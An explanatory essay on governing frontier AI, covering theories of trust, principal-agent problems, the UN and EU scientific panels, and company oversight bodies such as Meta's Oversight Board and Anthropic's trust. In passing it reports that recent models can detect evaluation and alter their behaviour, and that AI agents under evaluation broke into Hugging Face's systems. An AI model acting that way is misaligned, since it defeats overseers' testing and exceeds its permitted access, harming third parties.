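# Who should be trusted to govern advanced AI: expert panels, public participation and how to verify trustworthiness

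## What makes an overseer of AI trustworthy

Overseeing artificial intelligence (AI) means finding out what AI systems can do, limiting how companies build and use them, and checking that the companies keep to those limits. Most of the debate concerns frontier AI, a term for the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time and for the companies that build them. In the autumn of 2026, developers, governments, scientists and campaigners all call for oversight of frontier AI, but they favour different overseers. Some developers pledged in September to admit outside evaluators, and plans exist for an industry standards body. Governments point to their own laws and agencies. Scientists have a panel at the United Nations, and some campaigners want assemblies of ordinary citizens to take part. Under all these proposals, the public would have to rely on somebody else's judgement, so it helps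 to know first what would make an overseer trustworthy.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude that one party takes towards another, while trustworthiness is a property of the other party, so a party can be widely trusted without being trustworthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* makes this distinction and adds that trust inherently involves risk, because nobody would need to trust a party that was guaranteed to come through. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) also treats risk as part of trust. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that it will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control it. Trust can meet this definition even if it is unwise.

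In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a 2009 lecture, the philosopher Onora O'Neill gives examples of people trusting the untrustworthy and distrusting the trustworthy. Supposedly canny professionals handed billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, while some parents in Britain and Germany refused the MMR vaccine, which protects children against measles, because they wrongly believed it was more dangerous than the disease. O'Neill concludes that people should aim to trust only the trustworthy, rather than aim for "more trust". Opinion polls are little help with that. In a 2007 poll she cites, 90% of British respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said so of journalists, but these figures don't help anyone judge whether a particular doctor or journalist deserves belief. By the same reasoning, a survey in which people preferred scientists to companies as overseers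 of AI would be evidence about which overseer people might accept, but not about which one would be trustworthy.

Evidence of that sort is hard to get, for a reason O'Neill considers fundamental. Untrustworthy people have to hide that they are untrustworthy, because a fraud that anyone can spot fails at once, so a bad overseer will try to look like a good one.

In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), the political theorist Russell Hardin explains trustworthiness through what he calls encapsulated interest. In a passage quoted by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, he says that one person trusts another because the other values their continuing relationship, and so has a selfish reason to take the first person's interests seriously. A plumber who depends on repeat customers, for example, has a selfish reason to treat them well. The account appeals to people who design institutions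 in large part because it doesn't require anyone to be exceptionally virtuous.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to Hardin's account with the case of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well, but only because he wants them nearby to daydream about. He serves enough of their interests to keep them in the job, but ignores one that they would care about a great deal if they knew his motive. Hardin's account implies that he is trustworthy, when he is only reliable. The objection applies even more strongly to public bodies. An overseer that hopes to keep its mandate has reason to serve the interests whose neglect the public would notice, but it has no such reason where the public cannot see, for instance when it reads test results that a company never publishes. An overseer may also want the good opinion of someone other than the public. An official who hopes for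 a next job in the industry values a continuing relationship with the firms.

Mayer and colleagues focused more on what people look for in those they trust than on why those people are trustworthy. They reviewed earlier studies, some of which listed as many as ten characteristics, and reduced the lists to ability, benevolence and integrity. They note that Aristotle gave a similar list in the *Rhetoric*. Ability means skill at a particular task and does not carry over to others, so a firm may trust an excellent analyst with the numbers but not with a call to an important customer. Benevolence means wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit in it, as a mentor does with a protégé. Integrity means keeping to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. A party that consistently pursues profit at all costs therefore lacks integrity in this sense, unless the person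 relying on it approves of that principle.

Ability, benevolence and integrity can vary separately, and a lack of any one may be enough to undermine trust. A former AI researcher who still owns shares in her old employer may be highly able but leave the public unsure whose interests she serves. A consumer group may have the public's interests at heart but lack technical ability. Mayer and colleagues also propose that integrity matters most early in a relationship, because a newcomer can learn about it from third parties and past conduct, whereas signs of benevolence take time to accumulate. Most overseers of AI are new, so the public's relationship with them is still at that early stage.

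Mayer and colleagues wrote about one individual's trust in another at work, and they offered propositions for others to test, so applying their scheme to a regulator or a scientific panel is a stretch. Their three factors are also perceptions. The public could rate an overseer highly on all three even if it deserved none of those ratings, which is the problem O'Neill raised.

### The principal-agent problem

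Economists have their own account of why it is so hard to tell whether an overseer is trustworthy. Ross (1973) defines an agency relationship as one in which one party, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal, in some domain of decisions. The usual example is an employer and an employee, but Ross also mentions the state and the governed. People sometimes delegate jobs they could do themselves and sometimes jobs they could not. Oversight of AI is mostly the second kind, since few citizens could test a frontier model even if they had the time and the company's permission.

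The difficulty begins before the principal appoints anyone, because candidates know how good they are and she does not. She would need the expertise she is trying to hire to test them properly, and weak candidates have an incentive to describe themselves as strong. Economists call this problem hidden information, or adverse selection. The second term comes from insurance, where the people most eager to buy a policy are often the worst risks.

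Once the agent is at work, the principal cannot see how hard it is trying, a problem called hidden action or moral hazard. TheoryHub's *Agency Theory* traces it to three conditions: the agent knows more than the principal about its own conduct, their goals differ somewhat, and no contract can specify everything the agent ought to do. An inspector's report that she found nothing wrong reads the same whether she searched for a month or not at all.

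An overseer's track record is a poor test of trustworthiness when disasters are rare. Suppose that one AI system in fifty has a dangerous flaw, and that every flaw comes to light after release. An inspector who approves everything will be right about forty-nine systems in fifty, and has about an 82% chance (0.98^10) of a spotless record after ten systems. A perfect inspector would certainly have a spotless record, so ten good results do very little to distinguish the two. Waiting for more data is a bad solution if the flaw is the kind that kills people.

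A principal who hires someone to watch an agent must then trust the watcher too. In *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust*, the sociologist Susan Shapiro (1987) explains that the guardians of trust, such as auditors, licensing boards and insurers, are themselves trustees, with interests of their own and knowledge that their principals lack. She argues that each added layer can create new opportunities for abuse, and that people often respond to a betrayal of trust by placing still more trust in someone else. AI oversight has the same problem. The public relies on an overseer, the overseer relies on what the developer tells it, and somebody then proposes a body to oversee the overseer.

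Some guardians are useful despite Shapiro's paradox, and some arrangements clearly hold agents to account better than others. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) borrows a test from the political scientist Mark Bovens, under which an agent is accountable when outsiders can observe its conduct, a competent body can make it justify that conduct, and the same body can impose consequences. O'Neill would add that people without training must be able to understand the evidence. She points to consent forms that patients sign but cannot understand, which protect the hospital from liability but may leave patients trusting the doctor less than a short, honest explanation would. She also observes that public trust had fallen during two or three decades of stricter accountability. This does not prove that accountability caused the fall, and O'Neill complains that hardly anyone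 had investigated the link, but it is a reason to doubt that longer safety reports will reassure the public.

### Why AI makes the problem worse

Developers hold most of the evidence, including the models, the training records and the results of internal tests, and they can decline to share it. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) distinguishes this deliberate secrecy, which rests on trade-secret and intellectual-property law, from the complexity of machine learning, which experts as well as lay people often cannot understand. A court order can force disclosure, but a model with billions of internal parameters would still be hard to interpret.

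Rost shows the difference by comparing AI systems of very unequal power. COMPAS, a program that estimates for American judges how likely a defendant is to reoffend, did about as well as untrained volunteers. Its workings are a trade secret, but anyone with statistical training could check them if the law forced the owner to disclose them. Disclosure helps less with frontier models, because recent ones can detect that they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. This adds to the ordinary principal-agent problem, since an overseer might read all of the developer's files and still not know how the model will act once it is in use.

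Rost also suggests that oversight weakens as systems become more capable than their overseers, but the evidence for this is thinner. He compared six arrangements and rated all of them himself. The most capable systems in his sample also have the weakest institutions, which are the companies' voluntary commitments, so the sample cannot show whether capability or poor design explains the weak oversight. He acknowledges this and offers the pattern as a hypothesis.

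Many of the people with the skill to interpret the evidence work for frontier developers, used to work for them, or do research that the developers fund. Most of them may be honest, but an outsider who relies on them must judge motives that she cannot observe, and she has few experts without such ties to choose from. Mayer and colleagues treat ability and benevolence as separate, and it is hard to find both in the same person, or at least to demonstrate both.

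AI capabilities also change within months. A new model may do what its predecessor could not, so a careful assessment can be out of date soon after publication, and an overseer's good record on last year's systems is weaker evidence of how well it will oversee this year's. Older regulators face this problem too. According to Rost, the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,250 AI-enabled medical devices by early 2025, none of them generative AI and most of them narrow systems that its reviewers could still assess. The agency has had to create a special procedure for devices that keep changing after approval.

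### Three jobs, and two kinds of question

Oversight involves three jobs that require different strengths. Assessing means saying what the evidence shows. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body formerly called the AI Safety Institute, does this when it tests frontier models before their release. Deciding means setting the rules, as the European Union did in its AI Act, which attaches different duties to different levels of risk. Inspecting means checking that developers follow the rules, for example by using a company's records to confirm that it ran the safety tests it had promised before it launched a model. A body may be good at one of these jobs and bad at another, and much of the disagreement over who should govern AI comes from people having different jobs in mind.

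Assessing the risks of an AI model mainly involves questions of fact, such as whether it could help a person with no training in biology make a dangerous virus. The answer may be uncertain, but there is evidence about it, and someone who knows more is more likely to get it right. Deciding what to do about the risks also involves questions of value, such as how large a chance of such a virus a society should accept in exchange for faster medical research, and who should bear that risk. A virologist has no special standing on these questions, because knowing how large a danger is does not settle how much danger other people should accept.

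The two kinds of question are easy to mix up because measurements can contain value judgements. O'Neill mentions league tables that rank schools by average exam passes, which look factual but assume that a pass in any subject is worth as much as a pass in any other. A safety score for an AI model has the same weakness if it adds up different kinds of harm, because whoever picks the weights is deciding how much each harm matters as well as assessing the model. Inspectors also make a value judgement when they choose how much doubt about compliance is enough to report a breach, since a low threshold produces false alarms and a high one misses violations.

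Capture occurs when an overseer comes to serve those it oversees. This can happen without bribery if, in Hardin's terms, the overseer comes to value its relationship with the industry above its relationship with the public. Independence is an overseer's freedom, in its membership, money and decisions, from both the companies it oversees and whoever appoints or pays it. For example, an agency can be free of industry and still answer to a minister who wants a particular result.

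Writers often conflate two meanings of legitimacy. Rost uses it for a right to rule, which depends on whether an authority can justify its decisions with reasons that the people bound by them could reasonably accept. Abiri means a widespread belief among those people that the authority is rightful, which a survey could in principle measure. On his account, good performance does not secure that belief. Social media companies gave people far more access to speech and audiences, but the public still came to ask why a handful of firms should set the rules. An AI overseer could likewise be right about every risk and still be asked why it should be in charge.

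Sortition, the choosing of members by lottery, is one proposed way to make an overseer of AI trustworthy. Organisers usually adjust the draw so that the members match the population in traits such as age and sex. Because no company or minister picks the members, the body is harder to pack in advance. However, most members will know little about AI when they start and will need experts to brief them.

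## The case for panels of independent scientists

Citizens picked by lottery would need experts to brief them about AI, as most ministers and members of parliament do. Supporters of scientific panels want all governments to share one briefing. Experts protected from instructions by governments or companies would jointly report on what AI systems can do, what harm they could cause and how good the evidence is. Governments could then debate policy without first arguing about the facts.

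The need for independent panels is most obvious in countries that build no frontier models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the United Nations set up in 2025, found in its preliminary July report that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess these models. It cited estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers, and China 15%. A government without its own experts has to rely on the developers, on the countries that host them, or on consultants whose quality it can't judge. A panel offers a way around this lack of information, because somebody checks its experts' credentials once on behalf of every government.

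Supporters also argue that governments can't wait for certainty. The UN panel describes an "evidence dilemma", in which officials need evidence to make good decisions but it may arrive too late to act on. Scientists can help in the meantime by explaining what they know and how sure they are. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made the case for the panel by saying, "The world cannot govern what it cannot understand." In a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), its co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

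Panels of this kind usually ask their members to speak for themselves, not for their country or employer. Members of the UN panel have promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. This promise protects against orders better than against incentives, because a scientist who hopes to keep her job at an AI company knows which findings her employer would dislike without being told. Supporters can answer that a large panel dilutes any one member's influence, provided that the members don't all have the same incentives.

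### The climate panel as a model

Most proposals for an AI panel take the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as their model. Two UN organisations founded it in 1988 to assess published research on climate change, and it does no research of its own. Governments help choose the questions and nominate many of the authors. Scientists then write long chapters, and other experts and governments review the drafts. The authors condense the chapters into a Summary for Policymakers, the part most officials and journalists read.

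Governments approve this summary line by line. Their delegates meet with the authors for several days, and a sentence passes only when no government maintains an objection. The authors can refuse changes that would contradict the underlying chapters, which governments accept as a whole.

The main advantage of having governments approve a summary line by line is that they will find it awkward to reject the science later. The disadvantage is that any government can hold out against a sentence it dislikes. In 2014, for example, governments meeting in Berlin removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income from a summary on cutting emissions, although the material stayed in the longer report. The authors can block false statements but can't force governments to accept true ones, so the procedure protects readers against errors better than against omissions.

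Line-by-line approval is also slow. Oweke writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the IPCC's assessment cycles take six or seven years, and that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. AI advances too fast for cycles that long. The UN panel cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, a six-year cycle would span ten doublings.

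Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says that scientists on such a panel lose credibility if governments interfere too much, but that governments may ignore them if they work in complete isolation. In a white paper on the proposed UN panel, Morse (2025) likewise aimed to combine scientific rigour with acceptance by governments. Three recent AI panels have dealt with this dilemma in different ways.

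### How governments assembled three AI panels

The UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, which Guterres launched in 2023, recommended an international scientific panel. The General Assembly established one by consensus in August 2025, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provide for 40 members with three-year terms, who must produce an annual report and may add thematic briefs. Their work must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they can describe the likely effects of a rule but can't tell governments to adopt it. They also can't cover military AI, which leaves a large gap in any shared account of the facts.

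IISD, a sustainable-development think tank, reports that Guterres issued an open call for candidates in October 2025. There were more than 2,600 candidates, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, and three UN bodies with their own interests in digital policy reviewed them. Guterres then recommended 40 candidates to the General Assembly.

The United States requested a vote on the appointments, although such appointments often pass without one. The Assembly approved the list on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The US delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. The United States also complained, according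 to the Inquirer, about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel, and refused to cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

The charge of overreach is weak against this panel, which can't regulate or even recommend regulations. It makes more sense as a worry about what the UN might build on the panel's findings. The complaint about transparency is harder to dismiss. The UN published its selection criteria, but the Assembly voted on the 40 names together, so a government could not approve most of them and reject one. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it had "serious reservations" about the Russian nominee, citing his links to Russian institutions and a management post at a state-owned bank.

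The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March and released its preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The report's central warning is that safeguards are not keeping pace with AI's capabilities. It also lists questions the panel could not answer confidently, such as how AI affects jobs and how much it could help someone deliberately cause a pandemic. The next annual report will inform the UN dialogue in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

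A thematic brief published on 21 September shows how much faster the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can work than the IPCC. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About two months later, the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced an assessment of the breach. The panel concluded that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could keep control of more capable agents. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat uncertainty as a sign that the agents would stay controllable. The drawback of this speed is that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, as Oweke notes, and the panel released this one in an unedited version.

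The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* gives its chair much more control. The government commissioned Bengio to lead the report after the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, and he published an interim version in May 2024 and a full one in January 2025. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026), had an advisory panel with one representative nominated by each of 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries). More than 100 experts contributed and together had full discretion over the content.

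Governments can comment on the Safety Report but cannot veto it line by line, as they can at the IPCC. Under the UK government's published procedures, a secretariat collects the advisory panel's comments and advises on who should write the report, but the chair, Yoshua Bengio, makes the final choice. This speeds up the work but leaves a great deal to one person's judgement. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, so agreement between the two bodies is weaker confirmation than it would be if they had nobody in common.

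The European Union's Scientific Panel is more directly involved in enforcing the law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed 60 members to two-year terms, The Brussels Times reports. They advise the Commission's AI Office and national authorities on applying the EU's AI Act, including how to evaluate general-purpose models and decide which ones pose systemic risks. The Act also allows the panel to send the AI Office a formal alert about a model it suspects of posing such a risk. The Commission wanted a member from every country in the European Economic Area, provided it could find qualified candidates and still cover all the necessary fields.

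| Body | Who chooses its members | Size and term | Sponsor | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel | The Secretary-General recommends and the General Assembly appoints | 40 members for three years | Voluntary donors | Publishes annual reports and thematic briefs |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair chooses the writers; countries and organisations nominate the advisers | More than 100 experts, advised by 32 representatives | UK government | Publishes reports |
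| EU Scientific Panel | The European Commission | 60 members for two years | European Commission | Advises regulators and can alert them to risky models |

All three bodies mainly provide assessments, and none can forbid the release of a model. The EU panel is the closest to enforcement power, because the officials it advises can open an investigation. It also depends the most on a single authority, since the Commission both appoints its members and uses their advice. The UN panel answers to no regulator, but it can't demand information, so developers can ignore its questions.

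### Inclusion and ties to industry

The UN wanted its panel to be inclusive as well as expert, which meant a balance of regions and of men and women, a range of disciplines, and members from countries at different levels of technological development. The General Assembly also allowed no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation. The panel includes a philosopher, a physicist and a specialist in children's rights. Its other co-chair is Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

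In its 2024 final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, the High-Level Advisory Body examined seven major international AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries were party to all of them, while 118 countries, mostly in the global South, were party to none. The results would still affect people in those 118 countries. A panel drawn mainly from the countries that already set the rules might produce accurate reports but struggle to persuade other governments to rely on them.

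Panels should also be varied because people in different places run into different failures. The UN panel's preliminary report includes an example from Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, in which machine translation turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A group of English-speaking specialists in frontier models might never have looked for that error. The example shows that expertise about AI includes knowing how the systems fail outside the laboratory. It doesn't prove that varied groups judge better in general, a claim that theorists dispute.

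Nationality is an imperfect measure of variety, though, because people from different countries can have similar careers. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page lists two Americans, but eight of the 40 members hold posts at universities in the United States. Those eight include the members from Iran, Latvia, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Senegal. These members may well know things about their home countries that an American colleague would not, but they share employers, funders and professional circles with American colleagues.

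Inclusion can also conflict with independence from industry, a goal that governments broadly agreed on during the negotiations. Oweke counts four members, out of 40, whose primary positions are at large American technology companies. The panel's list includes employees of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce, none of whom is American. The member from Ethiopia runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. A rule barring company employees would have excluded him, and in a country with few well-funded AI laboratories it might exclude a large share of the people with relevant experience.

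Under the European Union's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025) rules, an expert may not work for an AI provider during her term, or have a contract with one that could affect her independence. She must also declare other interests that might compromise her. An earlier draft barred any financial interest in a provider, according to the ICCL's *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel*. The ICCL, an Irish civil-liberties group, wanted the panel to avoid even the appearance of a conflict. The adopted wording is a compromise, since shares in an AI company can give an expert as much reason to be lenient as a salary can.

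The UN relies on disclosure instead. A June 2025 draft only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest (United Nations, 2025). The final resolution requires disclosure at nomination and throughout a member's term, but company employees may still serve. The UN could have excluded them from membership and called company scientists as witnesses, since the resolution lets the panel consult outside experts informally. The panel would then have had the companies' knowledge without giving their employees a say in its conclusions.

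The conflict became visible in September, when a reporter asked panel members about former AI company employees who had warned that the technology could kill everyone. Joëlle Barral, the panel member from Google DeepMind, replied that scientists should establish what they know and that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Ressa, who works for no AI company, also wanted a more nuanced debate, so there is no reason to attribute Barral's answer to her job. But anyone who heard only Barral would have had to wonder whether her job influenced her answer, and members without such ties do not raise that doubt.

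### Doubts about the UN panel's independence

A week after the preliminary report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published a detailed criticism of it, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They stressed that they had no evidence of capture, but complained that readers had no way to check for it. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the Advisory Body that proposed the panel, so the criticism came partly from someone who had wanted the panel to exist.

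Their most concrete complaint is about funding and members' interests. The report names its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth came from the technology sector. It doesn't give the amounts or conditions of the donations, or include individual members' declarations of interest. Members must disclose their interests to the UN, but that doesn't help readers judge the members for themselves. Tucker and colleagues point out that the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The IPCC is less open, as its authors disclose their interests in confidence to a standing committee.

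The report discusses products from two companies whose employees sit on the panel. Its summary praises AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, and a passage on open models mentions GigaChat, which belongs to the Russian bank Sberbank. Neither mention is suspicious in itself, and almost any survey of AI in science would include AlphaFold. But the report's account of how the panel worked does not state whether members stood aside from discussions of their employers' products.

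Tucker and colleagues also accuse the panel of playing down disagreement. Its mandate is to document disagreements as well as consensus, yet the report presents a "broad consensus" and adds only that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". The panel does list gaps in the evidence and sometimes mentions that experts differ, but a gap is not the same as a disagreement. If nobody knows how AI will affect employment, readers need to know that. If 25 members expect large job losses and 15 don't, readers need the reasons on each side. The critics ask the panel to set out competing views and to grade its confidence consistently, as the IPCC does by reserving "likely" for outcomes with a probability of at least 66%.

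The panel's dependence on developers' evidence may be the hardest fault to correct. The panel warns in its report that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems, but the critics argue that the report's claims about capabilities rest heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. The critics give the doubling time of the length of tasks AI agents can complete as an example. This isn't their best example, because the best-known measurements come from METR, a non-profit evaluator, although METR needs developers' cooperation to test unreleased models. The wider criticism still holds, because a panel that synthesises existing research can weigh biased sources more carefully but can't supply independent tests that nobody has run.

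Tucker and colleagues also ask why frontier AI and catastrophic risk receive more attention than the everyday harms of existing systems, an emphasis that matches the research interests of some prominent members. Those members may be right about what matters most, and the panel could make that easier to believe by publishing how it chose and ranked its topics. At the vote in February, the UK delegate made a similar request, urging the members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling differences of opinion.

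The panel does not appear to have answered these critics directly, but its September press release addresses their question about whether governments could filter its findings as they filter the IPCC's summaries. According to the release, UN officials don't steer the panel's assessments, and the panel doesn't need the UN to check or approve its conclusions. The preliminary report had also explained that the staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on matters of substance. These assurances concern interference by states and UN officials and do not address the questions about members' interests, donors' conditions and internal disagreement.

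The critics propose published declarations of interest, a standing committee on conflicts with rules for when members must stand aside, and pooled funding that doesn't tie donors to specific pieces of work. Most of these remedies would require few resources, and none would slow the panel down much. They would also give outsiders some evidence of the panel's integrity before it has a track record.

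### From advising to ruling

Governments can ignore even a good scientific panel. Someone who believes that AI could cause a catastrophe, and that scientists understand the danger better than politicians or voters do, may conclude that scientists should make the decisions. In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan defends a general version of this idea, which he calls epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable.

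Brennan compares voters to a jury. If jurors convict a man without paying attention to the evidence, they wrong him even if he is guilty, because people who hold such power over someone owe him a competent decision made in good faith. Brennan argues that electorates owe the same to everyone their choices affect, and that they regularly fail to provide it. A single vote almost never changes an election, so voters have little reason to study the issues, and many are badly mistaken about basic facts. His possible remedies include extra votes for people who pass a test of political knowledge, and a council that could veto laws but not make them, with membership limited to people who have passed a demanding exam. A similar council for AI could block the release of a dangerous model but could not order any model's release.

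The best-known objection to rule by experts comes from the philosopher David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008), which predates Brennan's book. Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this gives them a right to rule. He calls the belief that it does the expert/boss fallacy. His reply to someone who claims power because they know more is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Similarly, a patient can refuse an operation even when the surgeon is certain it is needed.

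Estlund holds that power over people needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and he doubts that any list of experts could meet that standard. Reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. They may also suspect that a group selected for its education shares biases that nobody has identified. He still thinks knowledge is relevant to politics, and he defends democracy partly because he expects it to make better decisions than chance would.

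Brennan replies that although knowledge alone confers no authority, incompetence can take authority away. A jury that can't follow the evidence should not decide the case, regardless of who should replace it. The dispute is then about the replacement. Someone has to write the exam or choose the council, and the people excluded can demand a reason to accept the result.

The UN panel has already drawn objections of this kind, although it can only publish. The United States attacked the way the UN chose the panel's members, Ukraine objected to one of them, and researchers in Sweden asked whose interests they represented. All three complaints would matter more if the panel's 40 members could ban a product or close a laboratory.

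Brennan's own principle also counts against giving AI scientists such a power, because it requires competence in the specific decision being made. Whether to ban a model is partly a question of value, and scientists have no special standing on such questions. A legislature could still give them a veto, much as many legislatures let drug regulators keep medicines off the market. The scientists' authority would then come from the law that appointed them, and the legislature could revoke it.

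## The case for company trustees and an industry standards body

A company can give outsiders power over its decisions as soon as its directors agree, whereas scientists would need a law before they could veto an AI model. Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have each set up a body meant to advise or restrain the company, and all but Meta are now planning an industry standards body.

Supporters of these bodies point out that developers already have the knowledge and access that an overseer needs. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, co-written by former AI chiefs at two US agencies, notes that outsiders currently see a model only when its developer allows it, under a non-disclosure agreement and for one release at a time. A body that a company creates can read the company's files without a court order and examine a model while the engineers can still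 change it.

Companies can also act faster than legislatures. Yoshino and Lemos recount in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026) that in June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared talking to regulators with talking to Treebeard, the creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to a tree. A company's board can change a testing rule in an afternoon, but a law may take years to pass, and by then the models it covers may no longer be in use.

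Finally, a company's leaders may sincerely want to put safety ahead of profit but expect to be tempted later. They can make this commitment harder to break than a promise by giving people with no financial stake the right to choose the company's directors, much as someone going to a party might give a friend her car keys.

Anthropic's history shows why an ordinary promise isn't enough. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026), an essay by a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, recounts that Anthropic had pledged not to train or deploy models until it had adequate safeguards, but dropped the pledge in February 2026. Its chief scientist said such unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The writer is just as suspicious of governments, citing the US Defense Department's labeling of Anthropic as a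 "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of its models, and wants overseers who answer to neither companies nor governments.

### Google's council and the choices in designing a board

Google made one of the first attempts on 26 March 2019, when it announced an external council of eight people to advise it on the ethics of AI. They included a philosopher, a behavioural economist and Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against James because of her views on transgender rights and immigration, and the economist withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had held any of the four meetings planned for that year.

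Google had chosen all the members and given them no power to block a product, so closing the council did it little harm beyond embarrassment. The employees' complaint was mostly about values. They did not accept that James should help decide what counted as ethical, and technical expertise on the council would not have changed that.

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to Design an AI Ethics Board*, treat failures like this one as design problems. They ask what the board is responsible for, what legal form it takes, who sits on it, how it makes decisions, whether those decisions bind the company, and what resources it has. A board might advise the directors, oversee the release of models or take reports from whistleblowers, and each task needs different people and powers. They offer companies a toolbox and don't recommend a single board design.

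Members of a purely advisory board can still resign in public. In June 2022, Axon, the company that makes Taser stun guns, announced that it would develop drones armed with Tasers to stop school shootings. Its ethics board had recently voted against even a limited trial of such drones with the police. Nine of the board's twelve members resigned within days, and Axon paused the project. The resignations worked because they attracted attention, but they also left the company without most of its overseers.

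### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, went further than Google and agreed to obey its Oversight Board on some questions. Users who disagree with Meta's decision to remove a post or leave it up can appeal to the Board, and Meta can also refer cases. The Board chooses which cases to hear, judges them by Meta's rules and international human rights law, and publishes its reasons. Meta must carry out the ruling on the post unless that would break the law. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies, which Meta must answer but may reject.

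According to the Just Security essay, Meta chose many of the Board's first members, but the Board now recruits its own. Its 21 members come from every inhabited continent. An independent trust funds the Board, so Meta cannot punish a single decision by withholding the next payment. But Meta is the trust's only contributor, so the Board's long-term survival depends on Meta's willingness to keep paying.

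Yoshino and Lemos, who both sit on the Board, count more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations, and say Meta has adopted roughly 75% of the recommendations wholly or in part. The Board made that count itself, and the percentage gives a minor change to a help page as much weight as a new rule on political speech. Some of the Board's rulings have mattered a great deal. In 2021, for example, it upheld Meta's suspension of Donald Trump but ruled that the suspension could not be indefinite, and Meta then set a term of two years.

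The Board has less influence over Meta's general direction. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The Board later complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily, and some members publicly criticised the changes, but the Board could not reverse them.

Restoring one post costs Meta almost nothing, while delaying a frontier model by three months could cost a developer billions of dollars. Meta's obedience in cases about posts is therefore weak evidence that a developer would obey an order to delay a model. The Board also acts after the event, which the Just Security essayist considers too slow for AI. Meta can restore a wrongly deleted post, but a developer can't recall a model after publishing its underlying files.

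### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave its trustees power over who runs the company and left decisions about individual products to management. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' profits against a public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty. In 2023 the company added a further safeguard, a trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as an independent body of five trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security.

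The trust's power comes from a special class of stock, Class T, which pays no dividends and carries no vote on ordinary matters. Its holder can elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company's planned public offering. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It would have to appoint directors willing to do so.

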